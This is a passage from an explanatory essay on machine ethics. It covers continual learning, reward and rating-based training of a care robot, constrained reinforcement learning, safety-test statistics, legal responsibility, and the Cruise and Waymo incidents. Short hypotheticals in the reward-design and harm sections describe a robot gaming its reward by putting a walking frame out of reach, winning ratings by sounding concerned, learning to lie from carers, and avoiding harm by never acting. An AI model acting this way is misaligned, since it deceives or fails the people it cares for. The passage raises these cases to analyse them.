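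The weights (1, −1) would have solved both tasks, because crying would cancel the effect of a clear path. Training did not find them because no example in the second month's data penalized a change to w₁. Mixing quiet doorways into that month's training would have prevented the forgetting, and mixing in examples from earlier tasks also prevents it in large networks. However, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) point out that the stored data would then have to grow with the number of tasks.

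### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed a remedy that needs no old data. When task A ends, their method estimates how much each weight matters to it. During task B, it penalises changes to the weights that matter. Training then minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2)Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The symbols mean:

- θ is the full set of weights, and θᵢ is the current value of weight i.
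- θᵢ* is the value that weight i had at the end of task A.
- L_B(θ) is the loss on task B alone, a measure of the network's error.
- Fᵢ is the importance of weight i to task A. It comes from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information, and measures how sharply the error on task A would rise if the weight moved.
- λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.
- Σᵢ adds up the penalties for all the weights.

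Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with a stiffer spring for more important weights.

For the doorway robot, let the loss be half the squared error. Changing w₁ changes the score of a quiet doorway by the same amount, so F₁ = 1. Changing w₂ doesn't change that score, so F₂ = 0. If λ = 10, then λ/2 = 5, and the two solutions to task B compare as follows.

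| Weights | Loss on task B | Penalty for w₁ | Penalty for w₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 5 × 1 × 0.5² = 1.25 | 5 × 0 × 0.5² = 0 | 1.25 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 5 × 1 × 0² = 0 | 5 × 0 × 1² = 0 | 0 |

Training now settles on (1, −1), and the robot handles both kinds of doorway. The unimportant weight moves twice as far as before, without doing any harm. If both springs were equally stiff, with F = 1 for each weight, training would stop at about (0.92, −0.08). The robot would keep the first lesson but learn very little of the second, because a doorway with someone crying behind it would still score 0.83.

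Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks that learned to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Under plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks, and equal penalties kept it from learning new ones properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in its error rate. Kirkpatrick's team also trained agents on ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to a maximum of 1 for human level. Without the method, the agents' total score across the ten games stayed below 1, but with it they learned to play several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed in a replication with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, that the method greatly reduces forgetting on digits and slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

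The method requires a way to tell when one task ends and another begins, so that it can measure importance at the right moment. The Atari agents had a separate component that identified which game they were playing, but changes on a ward are rarely as clear as a switch between games. The method also preserves bad habits as strongly as good ones. If the robot had spent its first month on a badly run ward and learned to ignore crying, the penalty would make that habit harder to correct.

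### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Preventing forgetting is not enough, because a network can also become worse at learning new things, which Dohare and colleagues call loss of plasticity. To test for it, they trained networks to tell apart one pair of categories after another, such as cats and houses, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 1,200 images of each pair for training and 200 others for testing. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy would mean that the network was learning less well.

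The networks correctly classified up to 88% of the test images in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen close to or below that of a linear network, a simple kind with no hidden layers. Dohare and colleagues found this pattern with many network designs and training settings.

A simulated ant-like robot did even worse. It was trained with rewards to walk on a floor whose friction never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, and its weights had kept growing. Because the task stayed the same, the continued training itself must have caused the failure.

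The remedy that worked best, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is and occasionally replaces one of the least useful with a new random unit. In one experiment it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. A new unit has no effect on the network's output at first, so it does not disturb what the other units do. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn, apparently indefinitely. The simulated ant, whose network also had a small penalty on large weights, kept improving for all 50 million steps.

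However, this remedy could make a network forget rare events. At each update, a unit's usefulness estimate keeps 99% of its old value and adds 1% of the unit's latest contribution. If a unit responded only to signs of mourning and was inactive for 1,000 updates, its estimate would fall to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 of its earlier value, and it would be among the first units replaced. Dohare and colleagues tested how well networks learned new things but did not test how long they remembered old ones. *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (2025) tests a method for both, but measures memory over only the previous ten tasks, which is very little for a robot that should still remember its first year in its fifth.

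### Language models that train themselves

Dohare and colleagues used fairly small networks because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. Other researchers have since tried, on a smaller scale, to make language models learn continually. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes statements that follow from it, trains on them, and then answers questions without seeing the passage. The system rewards the model for writing statements that improve its answers.

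With no training on the passage, the model answered 32.7% of questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Training on statements from SEAL raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% reached with statements from the much larger GPT-4.1. But each set of statements took 30 to 45 seconds to test, because the model had to train on it first. One round of learning used 250 sets, which would take two to three hours if tested one at a time. When the model learned several passages in sequence, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. *STABLE* (2025) adds a test of each update for forgetting before accepting it.

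SEAL also depended on people to prepare questions and correct answers for every passage. These people had decided what was worth remembering, so the model learned only how to remember it.

To measure forgetting, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a small language model 20 invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked it about the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training repeated each fact in the same words, and 46% when it used 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences. How well the model remembered a fact depended much more on how the researchers taught the later facts than on how they had taught that fact.

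The model had not entirely lost the forgotten facts. When it failed every question about a fact, it still typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a statement of that fact. Most of its wrong answers contained material from facts it had learned later. Learning 20 facts from varied examples also lowered the model's average score on 100 unrelated questions about mathematics, general knowledge and following a format, from 81.0% to 62.3%. A larger model might lose less, and facts that contradict what a model knows may be unusually disruptive, but a robot on a busy ward might need to learn 20 new facts in a day.

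Saved notes avoid this damage. When the relevant fact was in its prompt, the original model answered 91% of questions acceptably, although O'Neill and colleagues graded these answers more leniently than those the model gave after training.

Some researchers are trying to combine fast and slow learning. In Google's Nested Learning, some parts of the network change quickly to handle immediate context, while others change slowly and hold more stable knowledge. Transformer describes a similar division in the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex learns gradually. Google's prototype did better than a standard transformer on several language tests, but Goodhart says it doesn't solve forgetting. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) instead replays a small set of examples chosen to represent everything the model has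 seen. Its method outperformed its competitors on average across five text-classification datasets.

### Robots that improve from their own work

Robots have made more progress than language models, partly because it is often easy to tell whether a robot has finished a task. *π*0.6* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, describes a model that learns from its own attempts and from people who step in to correct it. Robots running the model folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled how much work the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved their failures.

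*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports an experiment with up to 96 robots that shared what they learned. People first trained the robots with demonstrations and corrections. After that, the robots improved in a loop:

1. The robots attempt a task. An operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure and resets the objects.
2. When an attempt fails, the software takes about three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end.
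3. It looks for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet.
4. The shared network trains more often on what the robots did at those moments, and the whole fleet receives the updated network.

One task was to put a phone, its case, a charger, a cable and a manual in the right places in a box and close it. Learning with 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. People operating the robots by remote control succeeded 75% of the time. Across five tasks, the average rose from 81.0% to 97.3%.

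The improvement took a lot of practice. In one day, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts over 660 robot-hours, and people had to judge every attempt and reset the objects. Fleets of eight robots got worse at two of the five tasks, perhaps because they had too few successes to learn from. Each task had its own network, so the experiment did not test whether learning to pack phones would make a robot forget how to fold clothes.

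The final tests used two robots that had contributed no experience, and both performed at the improved level. This result supports the point that a hospice robot's software would work just as well in a new robot.

### The era of experience

In their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Turing Award winner Richard Sutton argue for such learning in general. Amii, a Canadian AI institute, summarises their proposal in *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) as a shift from learning only from human data to learning from a system's own interactions and observations. Silver and Sutton argue that a system that learns only from people will struggle to go beyond what people know. They want agents to learn over long periods instead of in short, separate conversations, and they want rewards to be based on measurable results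 in the world. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

The proposal supports the argument that a machine needs a learning history and surroundings that respond to it. It gives less support to the claim that the machine needs a body, since an agent could gain much of this experience through software.

Sutton's own research helps explain one technical doubt about the proposal. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, concluded that standard deep learning does not work where learning must continue, although they also found remedies. Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining problems are. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that researchers would not solve within a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested it might be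 easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. O'Neill and colleagues' results from July 2026 suggest that published methods had not provided one by then. The results from robot fleets fit better with Douglas's other prediction, that robotics would start working much sooner than people thought.

The systems that have improved through experience so far also built on human data. SEAL started from a trained language model, and the 96 robots started from a robot foundation model and human demonstrations.

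The most serious doubt for machine ethics is that learning from experience requires mistakes. Suppose 10,000 hospital robots each work eight hours a day and meet a grieving family once every 1,000 hours. They would meet 80 such families a day, and would need about four months to gather the 9,834 attempts that the phone-packing robots made in a day. If they began with the phone-packing robots' failure rate, they would treat about one in five of the first families badly. A robot can drop a phone thousands of times while it learns, but a hospital could not let robots learn how to treat grieving families in this way. The hospital would also have to decide what counted as a mistake, which is much harder than checking whether a phone is in its box.

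### What a machine could learn over years

By late 2026, learning within a conversation, saved notes and periodic retraining are all in common use. Learning from deployment is becoming a normal part of robot development. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of robot foundation models, lists it among the standard ways to improve a model after its initial training. The evidence for learning from deployment comes from well-defined tasks with a clear result.

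Continually updating a machine's weights can also work over long periods when the task is narrow. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested such methods on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as simply training further on the new data. But the system had only one maintenance task, which a designer had chosen in advance. None of these experiments shows that a general-purpose machine can learn from open-ended surroundings for years while keeping what it learned at the start.

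Engineers who wanted a hospital robot with a background would therefore have to combine the methods that work. The robot could save notes about particular patients and rooms, and its maker could retrain a shared network every few months on records from the whole fleet. The robot could learn a great deal about hospitals this way, but mostly from the fleet's experience rather than its own. The maternity robot and the hospice robot would receive the same weights, so each would have to use its notes and surroundings to work out how to respond to crying.

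This arrangement would handle local facts, which can be written in notes, and general skills, which show up in records from many hospitals. It would be much worse at local skills, such as knowing what a silence means on one ward, because a developer looking through records from thousands of wards would have little reason to select the few seconds of that silence.

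## The difficulty of teaching and checking moral judgement

Even with a robot body good enough for care work and a learning method that kept everything important, engineers would still have to teach the robot to judge well and then check whether it had learned to. An example from van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) makes both tasks look hard. An elderly person who has already had three glasses of wine asks a robot to fetch a fourth. Suppose we add that she lives in a care home and that it is nine in the evening.

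### Feedback that is rare, late and disputed

A program that plays Go finds out at the end of each game whether it won, and nobody disputes the result. A care robot gets much poorer feedback on its moral decisions. It has few to learn from, because most requests are for things like tea or a blanket and raise no moral question. Suppose a resident asks for wine and the robot brings it. If she falls six hours later, at three in the morning, a sleeping pill and a loose rug may have contributed. If she sleeps soundly, the robot gets no signal, even if bringing the wine was a mistake. The people involved also disagree about what the robot should do. Her daughter wants it to refuse, the resident says it is her own business, and the nurse thinks it depends on the evening.

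Susan and Michael Anderson would not let machines act on their own where ethicists disagree. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues reply in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, that deciding not to act is also a moral decision. For example, a robot that waited for the mother and daughter to agree would in effect have refused the wine.

Engineers could try to teach the robot with a numerical reward. Suppose it gains 1 point for meeting a request and loses 10 if the resident falls that night, and the fourth glass raises her chance of falling from 1% to 5%. Bringing the wine then scores 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on average and refusing scores −0.1, so the robot learns to bring it. If the penalty for a fall is 100 points, bringing the wine averages −4 and refusing averages −1, so the robot learns to refuse. Refusing becomes the better option once the penalty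 rises above 25 points. Whoever sets the penalty decides how much her choice matters compared with her safety, probably without considering requests for wine. The robot might also learn to prevent falls by leaving her walking frame out of reach.

When a robot learns from human ratings, people watch pairs of recordings and choose the better response, and the robot learns to do what they prefer. If relatives do most of the rating, it will probably learn to refuse politely. If 60% of raters prefer refusal, training pushes the robot towards refusing everyone, even though 40% disagreed. Raters who see a one-minute recording also don't know that it is the woman's birthday or that she started new tablets on Monday. Their ratings may also reflect how convincing a response is, as with the lay judges in Kilov and colleagues' experiments, so a robot could do well by sounding concerned.

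A robot that learned by imitating carers could copy their responses without learning when each is appropriate. When asked for a drink, one carer pours a small glass, and another lies that the bottle is empty. The robot would learn to lie too. A good carer may also base her decision on a medication chart she read at the start of her shift. If the recordings leave out the chart, the same request will seem to get different answers for no reason.

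Written principles would at least make the reasons explicit. But "respect residents' choices" and "protect residents' health" conflict here, so the robot must balance them. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes the Andersons' GenEth, which learns the balance from ethicists' judgements about example cases. It scores two actions on features such as harm and autonomy, subtracts one set of scores from the other, and uses learned thresholds to decide which action is better. Suppose bringing the wine scores 2 for autonomy and −1 for safety, and refusing scores −2 and 1. Bringing it is then 4 points better for autonomy and 2 points worse for safety. If the ethicists' cases imply that a gain of at least 3 in autonomy justifies a loss of 2 in safety, the robot brings the wine and can cite that principle.

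The Andersons and a colleague connected GenEth to a simulated robot that chose among six actions, including reminding a patient to take medicine and alerting an overseer. This makes the robot's reasons easy to inspect, but GenEth's principle doesn't help the robot work out the scores it needs. Whether a fourth drink lowers a patient's safety score by one point or five depends on her tablets, her balance and how far it is to the bathroom.

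Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, call methods that start from principles top-down and methods that start from examples bottom-up. They cite earlier work that describes a mixture of the two as the most promising approach. An example from Dennis and Fisher suggests what a good mixture might achieve. A robot in a smoker's home could check that he knows the risks and then let him smoke. Similarly, the care robot could ask the resident whether she knows that wine interacts with her tablets, and bring the wine if she does. This is sensible, but the robot has to identify the tablets as relevant before it can ask.

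### Learning about harm without doing it

A robot cannot use trial and error to learn which residents a fourth glass would put in hospital. The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is to count harm separately from reward and limit it:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and cₜ is the harm, which engineers call the cost. The discount γ, usually just under 1, makes later steps count slightly less. E is the average over everything that might happen, and d is the amount of harm the designers will accept. In a common version, the learning software sets a penalty for harm, raising it when average harm exceeds d and lowering it when harm is below d, so nobody has to set the penalty for a fall in advance.

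Someone still has to choose the limit d, and it applies only to average harm. If a bruise counts as 1 and a broken hip as 100, a limit of 0.01 a day allows one bruise every 100 days or one broken hip every 10,000 days. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that limits of this kind often leave some violations or make robots too cautious.

*SafeDojo* (2026) reports a recent experiment with robot arms that had to move objects, such as a bowl, without touching an obstacle. To keep training safe, the robot practised inside a model that predicts video:

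1. The robot's network proposes 16 ways to carry out an instruction.
2. The video model predicts what the camera would see in each case.
3. One classifier estimates how well the task is going, and another estimates the chance of hitting the obstacle.
4. Training makes the better proposals more likely, after deducting the current price of harm.

The table gives results from simulated tests with the obstacle close to the target. AEGIS is a filter that changes dangerous movements as the robot makes them, and SafeVLA limits expected harm but does not use a video model. The last column shows the average of the published rates for the 16 tasks.

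| Method | Task completed | Completed without collision | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 28.8% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 27.3% |

AEGIS had the fewest collisions but also completed the fewest tasks. SafeDojo completed tasks safely most often, but still hit the obstacle in more than a quarter of episodes. Its predicted harm during training was 0.101, well below the limit of 0.2, so a learner can be within the limit by its own estimate and still collide often. On real robot arms, SafeDojo completed 38 of 50 trials, 35 of them without touching the obstacle.

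The collision classifier learned from 750 simulated accidents for each of the four groups of tasks. The robot therefore needed examples of harm, which simulation could easily supply because everyone knows beforehand what a collision is.

*SafeDojo* defines harm as contact with the obstacle, recorded as yes or no. By that definition, a robot that delivers the fourth glass without bumping into anything has done no harm. The formula can cover any harm, including humiliation and broken trust, but only if someone includes it in c. Defining c therefore raises the relevance problem again.

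A general model of images and language might recognise harms that no designer listed. ShieldVLA uses such a model to score safety against a rubric, so people do not have to label each step. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested a version of this idea in simulated driving. Their system compared images with descriptions of good and bad situations, such as a car about to crash into a barrier. The share of episodes that exceeded the harm limit fell from 39.2% to 26.0% on the hardest setting but rose from 18.0% to 38.7% on the easiest.

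In a separate racing simulation, the scores gave no warning in the 40 steps before a collision. The image model, CLIP, dates from 2021, and a newer one might give more warning. Tetteh and Fleming also suspect that part of the improvement came from driving less. On the hardest setting, 28.6% of the new system's episodes involved no harm but achieved very little, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary system. A low harm rate can therefore be misleading, since a care robot could avoid causing harm by never leaving its charging bay.

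### How many trials would be enough

A high success rate can also hide unsafe behaviour. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that 15 robot systems succeeded at more than 90% of simulated tabletop tasks but did something unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. Testers therefore have to count harmful errors directly, and showing that an error is rare takes a great many trials.

Suppose a care home wants 95% confidence that the robot makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions. If the chance of an error is p each time and the decisions are independent, the chance of n decisions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, this is 0.9999ⁿ, and with a higher rate it is smaller. The run has to be long enough that a robot this bad would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it:

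0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 decisions without an error are therefore enough. Statisticians use the shortcut n ≈ 3/p, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the robot makes a single serious error, the same claim needs about 47,400 decisions. A perfect record over 50 trials, the number SafeDojo had on real robot arms, would show only that the error rate was below about 6%.

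If each robot makes 12 morally significant decisions a day, one robot would need 2,500 days, or almost seven years, to make 30,000 of them. A hundred robots would need 25 days, which is quite practical. But their decisions would not be fully independent, because a thousand requests from the same few residents are weak evidence of how the robot would treat anyone else.

Hard cases are also rare. If one decision in 100 involves alcohol and medication, 30,000 decisions include about 300 such cases. If the robot makes no errors in those 300, this shows only that its error rate in such cases is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about three million decisions. If the people checking the robot miss half of its errors, finding none in those three million decisions would show only that the rate is below 1 in 5,000.

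Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, note that test results are reliable only if the test cases resemble those the machine will meet later, which is hard to establish. They cite an experiment where fitting the training data too closely cut one learning method's accuracy by 10–25% on most problems. They add that even a mathematical guarantee that errors will be rare does not limit how serious those errors will be.

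Continued learning makes this harder, because the calculation assumes that p stays constant and an update can change it. If the maker retrained the hundred robots every 30 days, each version would finish its 30,000 decisions on day 25 and be replaced five days later. If the robots shared one set of weights that changed every day, each version would make only 1,200 decisions, enough to support a limit of about 1 in 400.

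A small update may leave most behaviour unchanged, so the old trials still provide some evidence if the maker can show which behaviour changed. But because of catastrophic forgetting, a lesson about wine could damage what the robot had learned about medicines, so testers cannot safely recheck only how it handles wine. Storing lessons as saved notes helps because it doesn't change the robot's weights, but a new note can also change what the robot does.

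Researchers can also check some designs by proof. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a program that chooses among emergency plans for unmanned aircraft. Each plan is labelled with the principles it would break, such as not colliding with people. Researchers verified that ETHAN breaks a principle only when all its other options are worse. They used model checking, which examines every state a program can reach, including rare ones. However, the proof assumes that the labels are correct, and a machine that learns from experience would have to produce those labels itself.

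### Who answers for a machine that has changed

If the resident falls after the robot brings her wine, her family will want to know who is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that for a learning machine the answer may be nobody. Marino and Tamburrini set out his argument roughly as follows:

1. Programmers, manufacturers and users may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do.
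2. So none of them fully controls the events that lead to the damage.
3. A person is responsible only for what they control.
4. So none of them is responsible, and since nobody else is either, there is a "responsibility gap".

Marino and Tamburrini reject the third step. They accept that moral blame may require control, but point out that the law often makes people pay for harm they did not control. Parents can be liable for what their children do, owners for their pets, and companies for their products, because whoever takes the profit should also bear the losses. A care home or manufacturer could be liable for its robots on the same basis.

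This answers who should compensate the family, but not whether anyone deserves blame. Formosa and Ryan mention a worry about a "retribution gap", in which people want someone punished but no suitable person exists. The gap is often smaller than Matthias suggests, though. A manufacturer that cannot predict its robot's behaviour still decides whether to sell it, and a care home decides which residents the robot serves. Either could deserve blame for its decision if it knew that nobody had tested the robot with people on medication.

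In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for giving no clear guidance on who is liable for such a machine's decisions. The Act deals mainly with what providers must do before and after they sell a system. Under the version adopted in 2024, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale and another after any substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next.

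Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Whether they apply to a particular care robot depends on its purpose and on which product laws cover it.

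The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. If a self-learning system performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm before it hits someone, the manufacturer must have an independent body assess that system. A machine that changes its own behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

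These rules suit a robot that learns within known limits, such as one that learns how firmly each resident likes to hold its arm. They fit less well with the machine in the four-step argument, which is supposed to discover considerations that nobody foresaw, because its maker cannot document the resulting changes in advance. If such a machine learned to fetch a nurse when a resident seemed confused, for example, its maker might have to show that this was still part of its defined task.

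### Whether to build such machines at all

Philosophers disagree about whether to build machines that make moral decisions. Reiter and colleagues reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024 and found that one argued for building them, two argued against, and seven took no side. Formosa and Ryan wrote the one in favour, in reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who wrote one of the two against.

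Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons, without human input at the time, about moral questions that go beyond safety. They distinguish working in a morally charged setting from having a moral role there. A therapy dog works in a care home, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, passes its estimate to a human operator, who decides what to do.

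Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that dangerous machines need safety features and restrictions on where people use them, as lawnmowers and chainsaws do. They give the same answer to the argument that complex machines need ethics because they are unpredictable. Nobody can predict AlphaGo's next move, but this does not matter because it only plays Go. They also doubt that anyone knows enough about moral truth to say that a machine judges better than people, and they worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

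Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only has to be safe. But they describe three kinds of situation in which they think safety is not enough:

- **Harm through inaction:** a safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it also will not rescue someone who falls in.
- **Conflicts between people:** a robot nurse with too little medicine for everyone has to choose who gets it.
- **Conflicts with other values:** a robot designed only for safety might press a patient to take medicine that he has a right to refuse.

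They would give a robot moral judgement in such cases only if passing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. They think the robot should usually bring the wine, as a relative would, because people do not normally force the healthiest option on one another. They argue that a robot without moral judgement would be no improvement, since it would follow a fixed rule whatever the circumstances. They are right that such a rule does not avoid the moral question, because if the robot never serves a fourth glass, its manufacturer has made the same decision for every resident.

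Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that the robot should call the nurse. There is time to do so at nine in the evening, so the wine is a weak case for machine judgement by Formosa and Ryan's own condition. Their argument is stronger when a decision cannot wait, for example if two residents start to fall at once and the robot can catch only one. A robot that hesitated as Winfield's did might catch neither. But such emergencies are rare, so testers would have very few trials in which to check whether the robot handles them well.

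Calling the nurse also takes some moral judgement. The robot has to realise that a fourth glass of wine is a reason to call her and a second cup of tea is not. Deciding whether to call is easier than deciding what to do, since an unnecessary call does little harm. But if the robot called her about every request, she would soon stop coming, and if it called only about situations on a list, it would miss whatever the list left out.

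## What deployed vehicles and software agents show

Researchers who design a laboratory test choose the situation, so they know beforehand what a machine ought to notice in it. Nobody chooses the situations that arise on public roads or the open internet, where the failures of self-driving cars and software agents are documented in detail. Self-driving cars have bodies and act in open surroundings, but they learn mostly between software releases. Software agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on computers, have no bodies, but the live systems they act on respond to them.

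When such a system does harm, it may have missed a consideration that should have stopped it, or it may have detected the consideration and disregarded it. Camera footage of a car running a red light does not show whether the driver missed the light or ignored it, and investigators likewise need evidence of what happened inside the system. A missed consideration is a frame-problem failure only if the system never looked for it. If the system looked for the right thing but misread it, the failure is one of perception.

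### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. Exponent concluded that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The taxi's sensors also registered the first impact, and it slowed slightly just before it reached her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three serious errors that came afterwards: the software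 was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the taxi had hit her, and where the taxi itself was. It classed the crash as a side impact.

That classification mattered because it helped determine what the taxi did next. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* that Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety, describes software that detected collisions and decided whether to pull over or stay put. The decision depended on features such as who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over clears the road and is often the safest response to a crash, but not when someone is under the car.

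Dennett's robot R1 made much the same mistake when it pulled its wagon out of the room with the bomb still on the wagon. The taxi had tracked a pedestrian before it hit her, and most people would suspect from this that she was underneath. A driver who saw someone disappear below the bonnet could decide to stay still without knowing which side of the car had hit her.

The comparison is not exact, though, because R1 had correct information about the bomb and never used it, whereas Cruise's software misclassified the collision. If it had classified the impact correctly, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was. The published findings fit two explanations. The software may have kept looking for the woman and lost track of her, which would be a failure of perception. Or, after classifying the impact, it may never have checked where she was, which would be a failure to recognise what was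 relevant. Under both explanations, the taxi moved without detecting her underneath, and nothing in the findings suggests otherwise.

Most of this evidence comes from firms that Cruise paid. Koopman's (2024) analysis of the crash is independent, but it had to rely mainly on Exponent's report, parts of which Cruise had withheld, and on a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Relying on these firms is a bigger problem for judging what Cruise told regulators than for working out what the car detected. California said it suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging when they met the morning after the crash.

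Engineers corrected the fault by changing the software, and no car learned from the crash by itself. According to NHTSA (2023), Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, updated those with a supervising driver, and promised to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. Like a rule about bereaved families for the hospital robot, the repair covers one known case, a pedestrian lying low in the car's path, and does not help with new ones.

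Ordinary testing was unlikely to find the fault either. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports Cruise's estimate that a similar collision could have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule n ≈ 3/p, where n is the number of test miles and p is the chance of a collision per mile, a test would have to cover between 30 million and 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

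### Stopped school buses

Waymo's cars have had trouble with a much more common situation. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. In Texas, this applies in both directions unless the road is divided. Few moral considerations are easier to write down as a rule, but the cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
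| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car in Atlanta fails to stay stopped for a school bus |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo writes to reassure the Austin school district about its software updates |
| Early December 2025 | The district has counted 20 incidents since the school year began |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo recalls 3,067 vehicles to update their software again |
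| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more incidents occur in Austin |
| 23 January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board opens its own investigation |

In a reply quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer complained that five of the incidents came after Waymo's letter of 5 November. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by the time the Safety Board stepped in.

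NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. Just before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on an undivided street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered no. The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

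In this case the car did the part that the relevance problem makes difficult. It picked out the bus from everything on the street and sent a human assistant the one question that mattered. It went wrong because the assistant's answer was false. The preliminary account leaves open whether the car's cameras had also detected the lights and stop arms. If they had, the car's design gave the assistant's answer more weight than the camera evidence, and the case would be closer to disregarding a consideration than to missing it.

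Handing a decision to a person helps only if that person is better placed to judge. A care robot might call a nurse, who can walk into the room, but the remote assistant was more than a thousand miles away and had to answer while traffic went past.

The other drivers' behaviour also shows a danger in learning from experience. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were not Waymo's, and a car that learned by copying the traffic around it would have learned that it did not need to stop.

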